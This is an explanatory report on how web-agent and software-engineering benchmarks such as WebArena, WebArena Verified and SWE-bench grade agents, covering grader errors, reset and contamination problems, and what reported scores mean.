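- *Required text* accepts any answer that contains the stored words. For a task that asks for a customer's name and email address, it looks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" separately. An agent that pasted in the whole customer list would pass.
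- *Fuzzy match* asks a language model, originally the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whether the two answers mean the same.

The route task needs the third method because an agent could write the walking time as "2:58" or "2 hours 58 minutes", and a search for the two times wouldn't detect whether the agent had swapped them. The grader uses GPT-4 to check each stored answer separately, with a prompt that frames the task as helping a teacher mark a student's work. GPT-4 can judge an answer correct, incorrect or partially correct, and the grader gives the point only for "correct".

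For tasks that change a site, the grader has to find the change before it can check it. Zhou and colleagues wrote a *locator* for each of these tasks, which can be a database query, a call to the site's API or a line of JavaScript that reads part of a page. In the forum task, the locator is the part of the script that fetches the newest post, and the required-text check then runs on that post's address and text.

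Navigation tasks use a simpler locator, the address of the page where the agent stopped. When the task is to show the merge requests (proposed code changes waiting for review) assigned to the user, that address must exactly match a stored one. An agent that reached the same list with an extra sorting option in the address would fail.

A check of site state can also be too weak. Wei and colleagues found a VisualWebArena task whose grader confirmed only that three forum boards were missing from the sidebar. It did not check for the subscription the task asked for, so an agent that did nothing would pass. They dropped this task and another that required a fact from the Wikipedia copy. In nine runs, the agent completed the second task without opening Wikipedia, because the model could already supply the fact. Real data makes a site more realistic, but some of it will also be in the models' training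 data.

### Impossible tasks and one sentence in the prompt

Some WebArena tasks have no solution. In one, the agent has to find the shop's phone number, which isn't on the site. The agent should stop and answer "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent reports that it can't find an answer or makes one up.

In the first experiments, the prompt told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 54.9% of the possible tasks as impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed the instruction, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, which became the benchmark's well-known baseline.

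The reported percentages imply that there were 36 impossible tasks and 776 possible ones, which makes it possible to work out the number of tasks behind each score:

| Model and prompt | Impossible tasks passed | Possible tasks passed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the sentence | 28 | 67 | 95 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 without it | 16 | 101 | 117 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 with the sentence | 21 | 50 | 71 | 8.75% |
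| GPT-3.5 without it | 3 | 47 | 50 | 6.16% |

Without the sentence, GPT-4 got 12 fewer impossible tasks right but 34 more possible ones. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so chance may account for part of the gain, but both changes are in the direction expected from the explanation.

GPT-3.5 did worse because it now failed nearly all of the impossible tasks it had previously gotten right. It did no better on the other tasks, since its usual problem was inventing answers or repeating invalid actions. Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore increased GPT-4's lead from 24 tasks to 67, with the same models, websites and grader. A comparison using only one of these prompts would have given a misleading idea of the gap.

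The impossible tasks also inflate very low scores. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without looking at a page would get 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the 2023 experiments, scored 5.05%.

### Scores since 2023

For comparison, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template. They completed 133 of them (78.24%), taking 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the task or leaving part of it out, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, so more careful people could score higher. The sample size alone gives the human score a margin of about six points either way, and GPT-4's 14.41% covers all 812 tasks, not just these 170.

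Agents have since closed most of the gap. OpenAI's Operator reached 58.1% in January 2025. The highest published score on the full set as of late 2026 appears to be 75.7%, for an agent from the Japanese company NEC that Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, describe. Much of their work went into the harness:

- The agent normally sees only the visible part of a page and asks for the rest when it needs it.
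- Instead of keeping every old page in the prompt, the harness keeps short descriptions of what changed, such as a new "Submit" button.
- One action scrolls straight to a chosen element, which replaces a long series of small scrolls.
- Before each step, the model proposes several actions, usually five at most, and the harness carries out the most common one. It can also split a task into parts for separate agents.

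The last item raised the score from 74.4% to 75.7%. The prompts explained the expected answer format but gave no site-specific tips, which several earlier agents had relied on.

This score isn't strictly comparable with older ones, because Oyamada and colleagues found that the automatic grader wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others, so three people checked all of its verdicts. They also report 80.4% on the tasks the students had attempted, and present this as beating the human score of 78.2%. They count 179 such tasks, although the original human percentages fit 170 exactly. A two-point difference on fewer than 200 tasks could easily be chance.

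Steel.dev's WebArena table has a different leader, WebTactix, with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks that the WebTactix project marked N/A. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 73.2%. Differences of this size matter when the top few systems are within three or four points of each other.

### How deterministic the environment is

Zhou and colleagues treat the websites as deterministic, but runs are repeatable only if each starts from the same state, and WebArena leaves that to the tester. It provides tools for resetting the sites, though Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read information and don't need a reset. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) object that WebArena and VisualWebArena keep changes from one task to the next, so one task can contaminate another.

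Changes left over from one task can make a later one wrongly pass or fail. If one task asks the agent to put a product on a wish list and a later task checks that the same product is there, the later run could pass whatever the agent does. If an agent deletes a review that a later task asks about, a run with no mistakes could fail. The score then depends on the order of the tasks, so two teams that run them in different orders are giving slightly different tests.

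Wei and colleagues checked for this in their own runs, in which site state built up over time, and found six successes that the grader had credited because of leftover state. All six were on VisualWebArena, where their tables imply about 645 successes in 7,686 runs, so the error affected roughly 1% of successes. That would hardly change a strong agent's score, but some of their weakest agents completed fewer than ten tasks, and removing the six successes changed one of the study's conclusions.

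They audited 37 WebArena runs and found no such case, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of several percent. The problem may also be worse for stronger agents, because completing more of the state-changing tasks leaves more changes behind.

A fresh container doesn't remove all variation either. Two of the models ran on the researchers' own machines, and when given identical input they repeated all 133 replayed steps exactly. One of them nevertheless got a different result on about 3 of 50 repeated WebArena runs. Wei and colleagues attribute such changes to the state of the site, the time of day and how long the login session lasts. Their audit found several ways in which supposedly identical runs can differ:

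- **Element numbers.** In their set-up, the browser gives the elements in the accessibility tree new numbers each time it captures the page. When the researchers shuffled the numbers on an unchanged page, the small Qwen model chose a different element at 20.0% of steps and the large one at 12.5%.
- **Links to the outside.** On the forum, between 1% and 2% of steps took place on the public internet, presumably because agents followed links in the imported posts. Nobody can reset those pages.
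- **Speed.** The model accounted for only 22% to 67% of the time a step took, and the browser and container used the rest. The forum's container was slower than the classified-ads one before any agent had touched it.

Slow pages can change an evaluation's result as well as its duration. If the harness reads a page before it has finished loading, the agent gets an incomplete outline and may act as if a button doesn't exist. A team with slow computers could then get a lower score with the same agent.

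These problems are smaller than the ones on live sites, and testers can fix most of them by resetting the sites before every task, blocking outside addresses and waiting for pages to load. But if researchers report only that they used WebArena, readers can't tell whether they took these steps.

### Control and realism

WebArena-Pro requires a reset before each of its 300 tasks. The benchmark starts fresh containers, waits until they are ready and logs in before the agent takes over. Kerboua and colleagues gave every task its own template. The 20 sites are modelled on services such as Slack, Notion and Airbnb but do not have all of their features. Of the tasks, 79 depend on audio or video.

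OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score of 62.3%. Both did worse on tasks that involved more than one site. Codex, for example, scored 67.2% on single-site tasks but 52.1% on multi-site ones. An earlier *WebArena-Pro* abstract, from ICML 2026, gave a best score of only 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later experiments added newer models and coding agents such as Codex, so both the models and the harnesses may have contributed to the rise.

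The team threw out every candidate task that a language-model agent solved on its first attempt, so the 62.3% doesn't estimate how much ordinary web work these agents can do. The grading also leans towards passing. A language model can often overrule a fixed check that rejects a result, but nothing reviews the results that the check accepts. Correct solutions that the task's author didn't foresee can therefore still pass, but false positives go uncorrected.

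Yuan and colleagues instead argue that the sites in hosted benchmarks are too clean, which makes agents look more robust than they are. So they added pop-ups and delays to their WebForge sites, which store their state in the browser. When a task involves changing something, the site turns the agent's accumulated changes into a code, which the agent reports at the end. A wrong state can produce a plausible but false code, so the agent can't tell from the code whether it has succeeded. The grader compares this code with the expected one and doesn't have to search a database.

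WebForge is easier to reset than WebArena, but AI agents invented its sites, whereas WebArena's GitLab is the real GitLab software with all its menus and quirks. Pop-ups make WebForge's sites more like the real web in only one respect. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on WebForge, completed 86.4% of the easiest tasks and 58.0% of the hardest, but these overall scores don't separate the effect of the pop-ups from that of the tasks.

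To measure the effect of website failures, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without them. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) built a tool that works on the network traffic between the agent and the site, so it can imitate common failures without changing the benchmark. They used it with WebArena, the live benchmark WebVoyager, and REAL, a set of imitation commercial websites. Agents reach REAL's sites over the internet, which saves testers the work of hosting them but leaves part of the environment outside their control.

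The simulated failures significantly reduced success rates. Some of the loss may come from the step limit, since each retry uses up a step and the *WAREX* experiments allowed the WebArena agent only 20. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of agents recovering from failures raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would become about 19%.

Simulated failures are better than a live website for comparing how well agents cope with failures, because every agent can face the same ones. They are less useful for predicting how an agent will do in practice, which depends on how often each kind of failure happens on the sites people use.

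## How often web graders are wrong

A faulty grader repeats its mistakes on every run, even after the websites are reset. Researchers who rechecked WebArena runs have found both false passes and false failures.

One forum task tells the agent to post a meeting notice that includes the date. The original grader checks for the text "Dec 15th" and fails a post that says "December 15th". *AgentOccam* (2024), which presents an agent for WebArena, lists this false negative among several grader faults, including a script that opens the wrong page.

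In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate that grading faults raise WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some of these faults come from the language model that compares an agent's answer with the stored one. For example, one task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model accepted it. The model also accepts an empty reply on impossible tasks. Other faults come from text checks that ignore extra content in an answer.

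Two audits from 2026, which looked for undeserved failures, found that graders make scores too low. This doesn't contradict the finding by Zhu and colleagues, who looked for undeserved passes.

### The arithmetic of grader error

Suppose an agent really completes a share s of the tasks. The grader rejects a share β of those completed runs (its false-negative rate) and accepts a share α of the rest (its false-positive rate). The agent's score is then

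score = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

If s is 60%, β is 20% and α is 5%, the score is 48% + 2% = 50%, which is ten points too low. With the same grader, an agent that completes 10% of the tasks would score 12.5%, which is too high. The errors cancel when s = α / (α + β), which is 20% here, so scores are too high below that rate and too low above it. The errors also shrink the gaps between agents, so a real lead of 10 points becomes 7.5.

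An agent that completed every task would score only 80% with this grader. When the best agents score around 75%, many of their recorded failures could be grading errors, so the share of tasks left to solve may be well under a quarter.

### Every failed run on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that makes repeated testing cheaper. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings, and people then reviewed every run that the grader had marked as failed. In each setting, the harness kept notes on what the agent had verified and what remained to do. In two settings, it also supplied written directions, such as which menu to open, for the 143 tasks that had them.

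| Setting | Action limit | Passed by the grader | Passed after review | Share of successes the grader missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 15.5% |
| Notes and directions | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 19.7% |
| Notes | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 24.6% |
| Notes and directions | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 19.0% |

The review added 9 to 14 successes per setting, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Across all four settings, 47 of the 468 failing grades (10%) were wrong. The rates in the last column are higher because they divide the same errors by the number of successes instead of failures. They equal β in the formula if all the grader's passes were correct.

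Reviewers overturned a failure only if the recorded pages, screenshots or final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text, and lists in any order unless the task specified one. They did not accept half-finished forms or the agent's own claim of success. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped before running it. Reviewers upheld the failure even though the agent's notes recorded substantial progress.

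Grader errors also distorted the comparisons between settings. With notes alone, GPT-5.5 seemed to complete six fewer tasks when the limit rose from 15 to 25 actions, but after the review the difference was one task. At 15 actions, the directions seemed to have no effect before the review, but after it GPT-5.5 had completed three more tasks with them than without. Neither corrected difference means much with one run per task, and Gan and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the directions.

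All of these scores are low for 2026. In the best setting, nearly a third of the failures came from the agent scrolling up and down without finding anything new. A stronger agent would fail less often, so the grader's mistakes would make up a larger share of its recorded failures. If the grader rejects 20% of completed tasks (β = 20%) and never passes an incomplete one, its mistakes account for 12% of recorded failures for an agent that completes 40% of the tasks, and 64% for one that completes 90%.

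### 150 failures from five benchmarks

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures and found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false negatives (10.7%, interval 6.7% to 16.6%). The other seven came from broken tasks that no agent could have completed as supplied (4.7%, interval 2.3% to 9.3%).

The samples for single benchmarks were small. Applying the same interval formula, Wilson's, to each one gives the wide ranges in the last column:

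| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, page addresses, site state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| OSWorld | Files and settings on a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
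| VisualWebArena | As WebArena, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow's business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |

The benchmarks differ because their graders check different things. All five WebArena errors came from comparing text. In one, the grader rejected the agent's answer even though it had correctly identified which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. WorkArena's grader checks particular fields of a database record, so wording is much less likely to cause errors. AssistantBench's trouble came from the live web, where agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. On OSWorld, the checks missed valid solutions that the designers hadn't foreseen, and one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

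The ranges for WebArena and WorkArena overlap slightly, but the difference is probably real. If the five wrong verdicts were spread at random among these 47 runs, all five would fall on WebArena about 2% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because WebArena and WorkArena are the two extremes of five benchmarks.

These intervals account only for chance in which runs were sampled, not for disagreement among reviewers. Two language models labeled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including every case on which the models had differed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% (Claude Sonnet) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). Without screenshots, the models also found fewer false negatives (8 instead of 14 for GPT-5.5, and 6 instead of 10 for Claude), so an audit that relies on text logs will probably miss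 many.

### Checking the passes as well

Both audits reviewed only runs graded as failures, so they could only raise a score. In the best setting on WebArena-Lite, nobody checked the 51 runs that the grader had passed. If 12 of those passes were wrong, the original score of 30.9% was correct and the corrected score of 38.2% is too high.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review both passes and failures in AgentRewardBench, their collection of 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on four models. They compared the experts' verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. They measured *precision*, the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed, and *recall*, the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed.

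The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. For every 100 runs that the experts passed, the rules passed 56 of the same runs and about 11 others, so they counted a third fewer successes than the experts did. This is the best evidence that web graders lower scores overall, at least for the models of early 2025. It isn't independent of the July 2026 audit, though, because 93 of that audit's 150 runs came from this collection.

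If the same precision held on WebArena-Lite, about 8 of those 51 passes would be wrong. The true count would then be around 55 tasks, or 33%, between the original and corrected scores. This is only a rough guess, since the agents and tasks were different.

Language models that act as judges tend to have the opposite fault. Lù and colleagues tested 12 of them, and none had a precision above 70%. At least three in ten of each judge's passes were therefore runs that the experts had failed. (WebJudge's agreement with people is a different measure, because it also counts the failures on which both sides agree.)

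Some developers have nevertheless replaced WebArena's text checks with language-model judges. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks graded by checking for required text and 45 graded by exact match. Its developers instead used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, and their agent scored 69.6%. Voting evens out random differences between judgments, but five copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The developers estimate that judging models are wrong 5% to 10% of the time. Their score also isn't comparable with scores from the original grader. The *AgentOccam* team avoided this problem by rerunning an earlier agent, SteP, with the same corrected grader it used for its own agent.

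### How two agents can change places

If a grader rejects the same share of every agent's good runs and passes no bad ones, the better agent still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. If that share differs between agents, their ranking can change.

Take the lowest and highest false-negative rates from the WebArena-Lite audit, 15.5% and 24.6%, and suppose that they belong to two different agents:

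| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really completed | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Share of those the grader rejects | 24.6% | 15.5% |
| Score | 45.2% | 46.5% |

Agent A is five points better but scores 1.3 points lower. In general, with no false positives, the order reverses whenever A's real success rate divided by B's is less than (1 − β for B) / (1 − β for A). With these two rates that limit is 1.12, so A could score below B even if its real success rate were up to 1.12 times B's. Running both agents many more times would only make people more confident in the wrong order.

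The two error rates in the audit may differ only by chance, since they come from 9 errors in 58 successes and 14 in 57. But error rates can also differ between agents for ordinary reasons. An agent that answers in full sentences will fail exact-match tasks that a terse one passes, and a developer who has studied the grader can tell the model what format to use. Lù and colleagues found such a difference on WebArena, where agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL ranked in opposite orders under expert and rule-based grading.

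### WebArena Verified

The most thorough repair of WebArena's grader is *WebArena Verified*, a new version of the benchmark that the software company ServiceNow maintains. El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) kept the websites and all 812 tasks but reviewed every instruction, stored answer and check. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checks that didn't fit their tasks, and replaced the grader's method of reading an agent's work.

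ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows how this works on a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023:

1. The agent fills in a short form instead of writing a free answer. It states whether it retrieved data, changed something or navigated to a page, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. If the task is impossible, it gives a specific status such as "not found" or "permission denied", which replaces the old "N/A".
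2. The grader converts each value to a standard form for its type. In the example, the agent had written "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the grader turns them into "january", "february" and "march". It has similar rules for dates, prices, web addresses and coordinates.
3. The grader compares the converted data with the stored answer and requires an exact match. It no longer searches for fragments of text or asks a language model.
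4. If the task was to open a page or change a site, the grader also checks a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site.

The recording lists every request the browser sent, with its address, its type and the server's response code. In ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, one example checks that the agent requested the shop's sales report with February 1 and February 28 as the start and end dates. The grader can ignore parts of an address that change every time, such as a session number. It doesn't have to find anything on the page, so a redesign won't break the check.

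The form also catches some false positives. Suppose the task is to find a piece of information, and the agent opens the right page and stops there. The original grader passed such a run if it checked only the page's address. The new grader fails it because the agent reported navigating when the task was to retrieve data.

The form and the recording contain everything the grader needs, so a team can grade a run long after shutting the websites down. If someone finds a fault in the grader, the team can fix it and regrade stored runs without rerunning the agents. Each result includes checksums of the grading code and the task data, which show whether two scores came from the same versions of both. Older WebArena runs don't have the form, so this method can't settle arguments about past scores.

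The new grader can still mark a correct answer wrong if the agent fills in the form incorrectly. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble with this, which is probably true of the form itself. But formatting errors still happen. In the best setting on WebArena-Lite, 9 of GPT-5.5's 102 failures came from actions in an invalid format.

Network recordings have gaps too. They can't confirm that particular text appears on a page. The released grader also infers a change to a site's stored data from the request and the response code, although the team's abstract describes the method as verifying that data. This causes problems for agents that don't work through an ordinary browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes one such agent, Baya, which can create a forum post without sending the browser request that the grader checks for. Baya's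 developers kept the clarified instructions but went back to checking outcomes. They passed a run if it satisfied any grader that suited the agent, and the agent they compared with Baya could also pass by satisfying the network check. Accepting any suitable grader reduces false negatives, but each additional grader adds a chance of a false positive, and the two agents didn't have the same set of graders.

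It is hard to say how much the repair helps. El hattami and colleagues report that it reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent they evaluated, but they don't make clear whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. A false-negative rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 17.8% if the reduction is relative and to 9% if it is in percentage points. The abstract has no figure for false positives. Comparing an agent's scores on the old and new versions wouldn't isolate the grader's effect either, because ServiceNow also changed the instructions and fixed faults in several of the websites.

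The new version also has a smaller set of difficult tasks, called Hard. It exists in two sizes, so a score on it means little without the number of tasks. The workshop abstract describes a set of 137 tasks, which cuts both the number of tasks and the cost of evaluation by 83%. The released package, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), has 258 tasks, a reduction of 68%. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* explains how the team chose the 258 but not why the number changed. The team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents and took up to three hard tasks from each category. They kept all 48 tasks that involve several sites and dropped every task that uses only the map, because of contamination. The name "Hard" is loose, since the predicted success rate is above 20% for just over half of the tasks.

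## SWE-bench: repository snapshots and hidden tests

Graders for web tasks check answers, page addresses and databases for signs of success. Software projects allow a more direct check, because developers write automated tests along with their code. SWE-bench takes bugs that developers have already fixed, gives an agent the code from just before each fix, and grades the agent's changes with the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. This produces thousands of realistic tasks that nobody had to invent. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works or accept one that the developers would have rejected.

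### How a fixed bug becomes a task

On GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects, users report bugs and request features by opening an *issue*. A developer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the official code. Jimenez and colleagues split each merged pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the *reference patch*. (A patch is a list of lines to add and remove.)

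The agent receives the issue and the repository (the project's folder of code) as it was before the pull request. On average, an issue has 195 words and a repository has about 438,000 lines of code. The agent doesn't see the tests or the reference patch, which typically changes about 15 lines in a single function. SWE-bench also leaves out comments posted after work on the fix began, since these could give away the solution.

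They started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in two stages:

- *Reading the records* left 11,407. The maintainers had to have merged the pull request, and it had to resolve an issue (often marked with a phrase such as "fixes #24") and change a test file.
- *Running the tests* left 2,294. The researchers installed each project and ran the tests with and without the reference patch. They dropped a task if anything failed to install or run, which removed about half, or if no test went from failing to passing.

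The second stage also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the reference patch created, because an agent can't guess what the developers named it.

These filters favor well-tested projects that are easy to install. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 tasks (37% of the benchmark), while the smaller framework Flask supplies 11. The second stage kept 52% of the candidates from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, but only 10% of those from Flask.

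### One task, from issue to grade

The task scikit-learn-13328 comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of its tools, HuberRegressor, fits a line to data while limiting the influence of outliers. A user reported that it crashed on true/false values, although a similar tool, LinearRegression, converts them to numbers.

HuberRegressor already called a function that checks its input, so the developers converted the values by adding an option to that call. Claude 2, a 2023 model, instead wrote a new function for the conversion and called it separately.

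To grade this patch, the SWE-bench program restores the original code, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the test file for HuberRegressor. Two groups of tests count:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. This task has one, which tries HuberRegressor on true/false values. It checks that the bug is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both with and without the reference patch. This task has nine, covering features such as sample weights. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work.

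If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the grade is

r = Π pass(t), over every test t in F ∪ P

where pass(t) is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails or doesn't run. A single failed test therefore makes the grade zero. Claude 2's patch passed all ten tests and resolved the task, even though Jimenez and colleagues point out that using the existing option would have been cleaner.

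Passing the fail-to-pass tests isn't enough, because a patch can pass them and still break something else. In an experiment where Claude 2 was given the files it needed to edit, 136 of its patches passed all of these tests, but 26 of those patches (19%) broke other behavior. Tests can also catch a fix that is too simple. In the documentation tool Sphinx, one section came out wrong when a certain setting was on. A model's patch made the code behave as if the setting were always on, and a test with the setting off exposed the mistake.

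In these 2023 experiments, the model read the issue and some files, then wrote a patch in one reply. It could not browse the repository or run code. When a text search chose the files, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-bench became a test of agents once people ran harnesses such as SWE-agent on it.

A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, all from test files that the pull request changed. The grader doesn't run the project's other test files, so it can miss code that a patch breaks elsewhere. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites research that ran all of a project's tests and found that some patches had broken other code in this way.

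### Why package versions matter

The HuberRegressor patch also shows how a grade can depend on what other software is installed. Claude 2 used the name `np.bool` from NumPy, the numerical library that scikit-learn builds on. NumPy removed this name in version 1.24 and restored it in version 2.0. With version 1.24 or any later version before 2.0, the patch would crash whenever someone used HuberRegressor, and the task would fail.

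A tester therefore has to *pin* each package, which means specifying its exact version. Otherwise the installer usually picks the newest one, and the same patch can get a different grade a year later.

Jimenez and colleagues first used conda, a tool that keeps separate sets of packages on one computer, to make an environment for each release of a project. The team later explained in SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) that this left too much unspecified. In April 2024 they added exact package versions, but results still differed between computers. In June they began grading each task in its own container. The reference patch, which is the developers' own fix, then passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

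Some testers still have trouble running all 500 Verified tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs internet access. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. If a model resolves 75% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%. Epoch AI says its own 16 exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it expects a much smaller effect because agents had already solved 11 of those tasks in at least one run.

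### Lite and Verified

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the SWE-bench team released a subset of 300, called Lite. They removed tasks whose issue has fewer than 40 words or contains images or outside links, tasks whose fix changes more than one file, and tasks whose tests check error messages. Lite is easier than the full set, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

Simple rules like these can't determine whether a task is fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of scikit-learn-14520, in which a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to phase out the option, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of their warning, including the version in which the option would be removed. An agent that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that text.

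To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of them gave it a 2 or higher. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, they removed 68.3%. OpenAI then selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

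The rule was deliberately strict, so the removal of 68% of the tasks doesn't mean that two-thirds of SWE-bench is broken. If the three developers judged independently, each would have to reject only 32% of the tasks for 68% to be removed.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick fixes, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks.

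Verified still covers a narrow kind of work. According to Brand and Denain, 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, nearly half come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The reviewers estimated that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, but those estimates may be too low. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had engineers complete four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

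Verified eventually stopped being useful for measuring the best models because they had solved nearly all the tasks they could and contamination was hard to rule out (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

### SWE-Bench Pro

The company Scale AI designed a successor with larger tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, note that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. They left out such small fixes, and their reference patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The original version had 1,865 tasks from 41 projects:

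| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, for checking later whether agents have overfitted to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects have copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The team expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but a license doesn't show that no company did. Using private code from startups is better protection against such training.

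Agents did much worse on the private code. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. Contamination could explain some of the difference, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with, and these scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite the issues and add a list of requirements. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the task gives their names. The original SWE-bench had to drop such tasks, which excluded many new features because a feature often needs new functions. The added detail makes grading fairer, but it leaves the agent less to figure out about what the user wants.

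The best agent in the first experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-agent harness, resolved 43.6% of the public tasks. Dan and colleagues report scores from 87.2% to 99.4% on a repaired version from 2026.

### Benchmarks that add new tasks

Any fixed set of public tasks becomes less trustworthy over time because newer models train on data that may include the solutions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) therefore planned monthly additions to SWE-bench-Live, the benchmark introduced in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025.

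Setting up the environments is the slowest part of making such tasks, so the team automated it. A language-model agent reads a project's instructions, installs it in a container, runs its tests and tries again if they fail. The installer gets suitable versions from a modified package index that hides everything released after the date of the code. The team then runs each task's tests several times and keeps only tasks with consistent results.

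SWE-rebench, another benchmark, also collects fresh GitHub issues automatically. A later version covers many programming languages and mainly supplies tasks for training agents.

New tasks reduce contamination but make it harder to compare scores over time. The smaller version of SWE-bench-Live has 50 tasks from each of six months. If an agent can solve 40% of such tasks on average, its score on a random 50 has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the difference between its scores in two months has a standard deviation of about 10 points. An agent that scores 35% one month and 50% the next may not have improved, because chance or easier tasks could explain the difference.

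As with live websites, a fair comparison requires running both agents on the same tasks. Old tasks may favor the newer model, which is more likely to have seen the solutions. New tasks avoid this, but the tester has to run the older agent again, and its model may no longer be available. Tasks also don't stay new for long. A bug from March 2025 was new to models trained on data up to 2024, but the whole first release of SWE-bench-Live is old for the models of late 2026.

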